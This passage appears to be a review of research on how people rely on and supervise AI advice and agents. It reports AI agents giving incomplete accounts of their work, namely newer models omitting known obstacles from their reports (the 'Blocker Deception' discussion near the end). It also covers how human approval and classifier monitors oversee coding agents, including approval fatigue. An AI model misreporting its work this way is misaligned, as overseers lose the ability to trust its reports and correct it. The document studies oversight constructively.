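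Results from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also suggest that seeing an answer matters. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. This difference did not appear when participants answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

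### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI that can detect when its advice is likely to be wrong could withhold it. Suppose an AI would be right on 80 of 100 questions, and it withholds advice on 20 questions, including 12 of the 20 it would get wrong. The advice it still gives is 90 percent accurate. Someone who accepts all of that advice and gets half of the other 20 questions right makes 18 errors, compared with 20 if the AI had advised on every question and they had always accepted. Someone who gets only a quarter of those 20 right makes 23 errors. Withholding advice therefore helps only people who do better than the AI would have on the withheld questions.

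Abstention by the AI may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 online participants who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

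Some participants received AI advice on every decision. Others read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw the message "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. The researchers picked those two decisions at random, so withholding advice did not make the remaining advice any better. They then compared how often the two groups switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

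| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest. Abstention affected the two groups differently (p = 0.016), but the fall among the other 340 people could be due to chance. Actual accuracy did not predict who responded well to abstention, so people's opinion of their own skill seems to have mattered instead.

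Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. Among those who had first chosen a poor option, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent over the session if the AI always advised, but went from 61 to 67 percent if it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to a lighter mental burden, which these participants rated at 2.1 out of 5 with abstention and 2.6 without. By their own estimate, however, the lighter burden accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points in the total difference in acceptance.

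The experiment can show a change in disuse but not in misuse, because the AI always recommended a good option. Among self-rated experts, abstention appears to have reduced disuse, and an exploratory analysis suggests that it made their final choices more accurate. They might also have accepted more bad advice if there had been any, because they had read that the AI gave advice only when it could help. Abstention had no measurable benefit for participants who did not rate themselves as experts, and novices who know they are novices are more like this group.

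### How the measures compare

The table compares the measures by their effects on both kinds of error. The drawbacks listed are those recorded in the experiments, and they could change in regular use if people get faster or stop paying attention.

| Measure | What it changes | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the task | Sometimes less misuse; appeals for scepticism can increase disuse | A few seconds | Mixed: the same warning worked in one experiment and not in the next |
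| Disclaimer on each answer | Perhaps less of both errors on reasoning questions; unclear for estimates | Almost none | Weak: one borderline result |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | Less misuse on reasoning questions, probably more disuse | More reading time; people like the advice less | Limited: one experiment |
| Hidden answer | Less misuse, more disuse | Up to about twice the time on the advice | Limited: one experiment, clearest for estimates |
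| Explanation | Usually more acceptance of right and wrong advice | A few seconds to read | Fairly strong: several experiments agree |
| Sources or evidence | Less of both errors | About 20 seconds per question; many people never open links | Moderate: one direct comparison |
| Forced thinking | Less misuse; effect on disuse unclear | Effort and frustration | Moderate for misuse, weak for disuse |
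| Abstention | Less disuse among self-rated experts; no clear benefit for others | People decide the remaining cases alone | Limited: one experiment without any wrong advice |

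## Non-experts supervising AI agents and language models

Disclaimers, source links and hidden answers change how a person receives a single recommendation. An AI agent carries out a whole job, such as booking a trip or repairing a program. Its supervisor may approve a plan before the work starts, permit particular actions along the way, and accept the finished work or send it back. Each decision has the same four possible outcomes as a decision about a piece of advice.

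| Decision | Correct acceptance | Misuse | Disuse | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A sound plan goes ahead | A flawed plan goes ahead | The person rejects a sound plan | The person stops a flawed plan |
| Permission | A harmless action goes ahead | A harmful action goes ahead | The person blocks a harmless action | The person blocks a harmful action |
| Finished work | The person accepts good work | The person accepts faulty work | The person sends back good work | The person sends back faulty work |

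A plan can contain both correct and incorrect steps, so a person who approves it with one click may accept good and bad advice together. The person can often edit the plan too, and may then make a new kind of error by turning a sound plan into a flawed one.

The supervisor also has less to check the work against. A student in the vehicle task could compare the Recommender's chart with the map, but someone who has asked an agent to reorganise 300 files will probably read the agent's summary instead of opening the files. Even opening them may not help a novice who is worse at the job than the agent.

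Many agents can also act without asking. If an agent with standing permission deletes the wrong file and its supervisor fails to notice and step in, the supervisor has made an omission error without accepting any particular recommendation.

### Approving almost every request

The most detailed published figures on approvals come from the AI company Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for writing and running computer programs. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed.

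Many users may well click without reading, as Anthropic infers from the 97 percent approval rate, but the rate doesn't show this. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect supervisor would approve 99 percent. A supervisor who rejects 30 requests approves 97 percent, whether those 30 include all the harmful ones or none of them.

Users may also reject plans more often than single requests because plans contain more steps, which weakens the higher rejection rate as evidence of careful reading. A user who objects to 3 percent of individual steps, and rejects any plan containing such a step, will reject 39 percent of 16-step plans without reading them any more closely than single requests.

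Planted errors are a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured. 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected the command. They rejected it about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

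That decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports elsewhere that users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so they have plenty of time to form the habit. But people who click quickly also get through more requests, so some of the decline may reflect which users reached the fiftieth request rather than a loss of attention.

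The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code was not theirs. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands they rejected, so it is unknown how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they rejected 3 percent of harmless requests, the rate at which ordinary users reject all requests, they were about 4.5 times as likely to reject a dangerous request as a harmless one. With 10 dangerous requests in 1,000, they would catch between one and two and reject about 30 harmless ones. Such checking is worthwhile only if a dangerous command does more than about 22 times as much harm as a needless rejection, as deleting a company's database easily would.

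Anthropic ran the study to support a change in its product. In "auto mode", a second AI system (a classifier) reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or out of bounds. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more.

This is a company's own test of a feature it was promoting, and a high block rate means little without the rate of needless blocks. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety checks had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

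Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Claude Code may now prompt these users for a decision after the classifier has blocked something, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. More of the requests they see should therefore be risky, so habitually approving 97 percent of them would do more damage than before.

### How supervision changes with experience

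Even before auto mode became the default, many people had stopped approving actions one by one. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions (a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops). This is compatible with their greater use of automatic approval, because a user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user who has switched to automatic approval has to interrupt. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise and have not necessarily stopped supervising.

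The interruption rate is as hard to interpret as the approval rate. Claude classified 32 percent of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had received enough help to continue alone. An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error, and the number of errors that passed without an interruption is unknown.

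Supervisors can also intervene less often as an agent's work improves. Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

These figures also don't show how any one person changes. People who stay for 750 sessions may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while more cautious users left. "Experience" here means time with the product rather than programming skill, so someone with no training in programming could count as an experienced user.

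### Checking and editing plans

Unlike studies of usage data, experiments can control factors such as who gets to intervene and whether an agent's plan is sound. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 online participants an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Three of the six plans contained a flaw.

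About half the participants could edit the plan. Separately, about half could check each action before it went ahead and correct or replace it. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. The table shows how often each group ended with the right result. The "trusted" column is calculated from the published averages for the 127 people who saw the original plans and could not edit them.

| Job | Original plan | Trusted the plan | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
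|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Sound | 95% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 86% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

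At this stage, participants trusted 87 percent of the flawed plans and 87 percent of the sound ones, so they did not distinguish between them.

The researchers' scoring is questionable because they asked people whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, but marked the answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan had a flaw, yet the agent usually completed the payment anyway. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants would not do much better if they were judged by results, because their trust varied only between 81 and 95 percent, while the agent's success without help varied between 0 and 98 percent.

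People judged the agent more accurately after seeing its work. In the currency task, the agent was supposed to make two transactions, but the plan combined them into one step and the agent made only one. Of the participants who could not edit this plan, 84 percent trusted it beforehand, and about 54 percent still trusted the outcome afterwards, even though the job was incomplete.

Involvement helped when people could fix a specific fault. Editing the currency plan let people split its overloaded step, but only about one in eight got the right result, even after a tutorial on how plans should look. Checking the AI's actions let some people correct the itinerary for Japan, but at least three-quarters still got the wrong trip.

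Editing lowered the quality of all three plans that were already sound, and success with the alarm fell from about 92 to 79 percent. Overall, the four groups' success rates did not differ significantly, and those who edited plans found the work more demanding and frustrating. He and colleagues excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans, so the results may understate the harm that editing can do.

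GPT-3.5 is now far behind current models, and a better agent would make fewer mistakes. If people kept editing plans as they did in this experiment, their edits would then improve flawed plans less often and damage sound ones more often. Letting users ask the agent about a suspicious step without rewriting it might avoid some of that damage, but the experiment did not offer this option at the planning stage.

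### Letting an AI act on a team's behalf

With automatic approval, a person decides, without knowing what an agent will do, whether to let it act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of delegation alongside ordinary advice-taking in two trivia tournaments. The 23 players had competed for 3.2 years on average, and some had appeared on national game shows, so they were not novices. They played in teams of up to three people and two AI agents.

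In one type of question, a moderator read clues from hard to easy, and any player could answer at any moment. An AI teammate answered without asking the humans. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could reduce its score. A team that no longer trusted an AI could mute it for the rest of the game.

Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates at times than they would have by leaving them active. The researchers estimated that the teams achieved 79 percent of the gain available to someone who knew every question and AI answer in advance. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too readily and lost the benefit of its AI teammates' correct answers.

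Only 9 percent of the muting decisions came at the ideal moment, and 73 percent came too late. Gor and colleagues treat the late ones as over-reliance, but teams need some delay to gather evidence, because the ideal policy mutes an AI before its first damaging mistake and a team can learn from mistakes only after they happen. The 18 percent of decisions that came too early are more clearly errors, since they were almost 10 questions too soon on average in 20-question games.

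In the other type of question, teams agreed on an answer, saw both AI teammates' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and then chose a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8 to 81.7 percent. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers, which would require knowing the truth, would have given 77.6 percent. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.7 percent of the cases where they could have done so, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9 percent.

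These rates are far lower than most in this field, partly because the teams had two advisers. Teams were always right when they revised an answer because the AIs agreed with each other, but only 52 percent of the time when they relied on stated confidence. However, when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5 percent of the time.

Teams also got better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed, from 27 percent of the time at first to 75 percent by the end. The players knew the subject and repeatedly saw which teammates had been right, two advantages that a novice with a single agent lacks.

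### When the assistant knows more than the person

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of people supervising a model that outperformed them. They chose questions on which the model did better than non-experts but worse than experts. Some came from exams in many subjects, and others were about long texts that participants had too little time to read. Non-experts answered with help from the model but not from experts, and the researchers checked their answers against the correct ones.

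People who discussed questions with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or people working alone. Conversation may have helped, as it seems to have in Riedl and Weidmann's study.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) used human advisers who had read a text that the judge had not. Judges were right 74 percent of the time with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 84 percent with two advisers who argued for opposite answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as advisers. People who read the models' debates were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who did not.

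A single assistant that argues for a wrong answer can still do great harm, as shown by the students who kept following a model that was never right. Debate helps by giving the person a second adviser with a reason to point out what the first left out, but most people who supervise an agent have only the agent's account.

### Problems that the agent's report leaves out

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to update the prices of 200 products. The file with 12 of the new prices is missing, so the agent updates the other 188 and reports that it has updated the prices. The owner sees nothing wrong in the report and accepts the work. Accepting it is misuse, because the work is incomplete. The owner has also made an omission error, which rereading the report would not have prevented. The owner could have discovered the 12 old prices only by checking the shop's pages or asking the agent what it had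 been unable to do.

New models do not always report such problems more reliably than older ones. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers and users intend. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* explains that the increase appeared in two tests, where the obstacle might be a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

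OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Whether or not "deception" is the right word, the supervisor still receives a report that appears to describe complete success.

Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in 10 of every 100 jobs, and its supervisor accepts the work unless the agent reports an obstacle.

| | Agent reports 9 of 10 obstacles | Agent reports 7 of 10 obstacles |
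|---|---|---|
| Reports with no obstacle | 91 | 93 |
| Hidden obstacles among them | 1 | 3 |
| Supervisor's approval rate | 91% | 93% |
| Clean reports to check per hidden obstacle found | 91 | 31 |

The supervisor behaves the same way in both columns but makes three times as many errors with the less complete reports. The approval rate rises by two points, which an employer could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent's work. The supervisor should now check clean reports more often, since each check is three times as likely to find a problem, but could not tell this from the reports alone.
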